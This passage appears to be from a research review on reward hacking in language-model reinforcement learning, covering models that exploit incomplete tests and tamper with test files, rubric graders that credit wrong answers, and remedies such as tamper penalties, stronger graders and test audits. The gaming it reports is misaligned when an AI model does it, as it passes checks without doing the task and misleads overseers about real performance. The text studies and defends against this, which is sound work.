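| Model begins to judge correctness well | 27 |
| Model begins to predict what the tests accept | 47 |
| Model begins to explain how a wrong answer could pass | 103 |
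| At least 25% of answers are hacks, in two evaluations in a row | 164 |

Real success peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%.

The replies helped predict later hacking. Versions of the model that did well on all three questions but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time twenty steps later. Versions that did poorly on the questions but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

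The step numbers depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Judging correctness is a normal part of learning to program, so explaining how a wrong answer could pass is a more specific warning sign than judging correctness. But the questions may prompt reasoning that the model wouldn't otherwise use.

The researchers also tried changing the tests at step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks. Closing two of the three loopholes moved most of the hacking to the one that remained, where it reached 49% to 61%, depending on the loophole. Switching to the complete tests cut hacking to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, so the model had not forgotten the exploit while it behaved well under the better grader.

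### Stronger rubric graders and incomplete rubrics

A grader can misapply a rubric's criteria, or the rubric can leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these two problems. It measures misapplied criteria by the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models rejects. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects. Common mistakes included accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for something the answer only implied.

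Using the stronger grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out. The panel could share the graders' biases, but all three models agreed on the direction of these changes.

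*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubrics before training starts.

### Remedies and how well they worked

| Remedy | Task | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that ignores names | Train puzzles | Gap of 3.5 points out of 10 | Near 0 |
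| Remove tampered solutions from imitation data | Number puzzle | More than 96% cheating | Near 0 |
| Penalty for detected tampering | Programming problems, after training on the puzzle | 38% cheating | 15% |
| Stronger rubric grader | Medical questions | 65% of new credits wrong by the end | 15% to 21% |
| Train the judge on inputs that had fooled it | Maths | 655 false acceptances per run | 42 |

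Removing the tampered solutions also gave the best real performance in Countdown-Code, with about 78% of puzzles solved. This removal requires an exact check of the imitation data, but only once. Telling the model not to edit the tests reduced cheating too, but real success fell to zero with a strict instruction and to about 40% with a milder one.

The penalty is weak when puzzles are hard. A tampered answer gets $1-p$, with $p$ up to 0.75, and an honest failure gets 0. If a group of eight contains one tampered answer and seven honest failures, the formula at the start of this section gives the tampered answer an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 (no penalty) or 0.25 (the largest penalty). The penalty reduces that advantage only when the group also contains an honest success.

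Stricter tests don't always improve the trained model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, loose tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but performance on separate problems differed by only 0.20 points. The loose tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model didn't learn to produce more of them.

Adding more graders may help only a little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine model judges made so many of the same mistakes that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, although another study had better results. Neither study tested the combined votes as a training reward.

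Using a trusted grader on some steps can also help, but it may be needed often. In the experiments with planted errors, using one on every tenth step was enough to keep learning going where it would otherwise have stalled, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

Fixes to graders need testing too. In Rajan's audit, a model judge classified seven exploitable tasks as fixed by new tests, but running the tests showed that only one was. Rajan had better results by keeping a new test only if the reference repair passed it and the wrong repair failed. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in one set of training data. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking graders this way before training, when they are still easy to fix.

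There is little evidence so far that most of these remedies work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.
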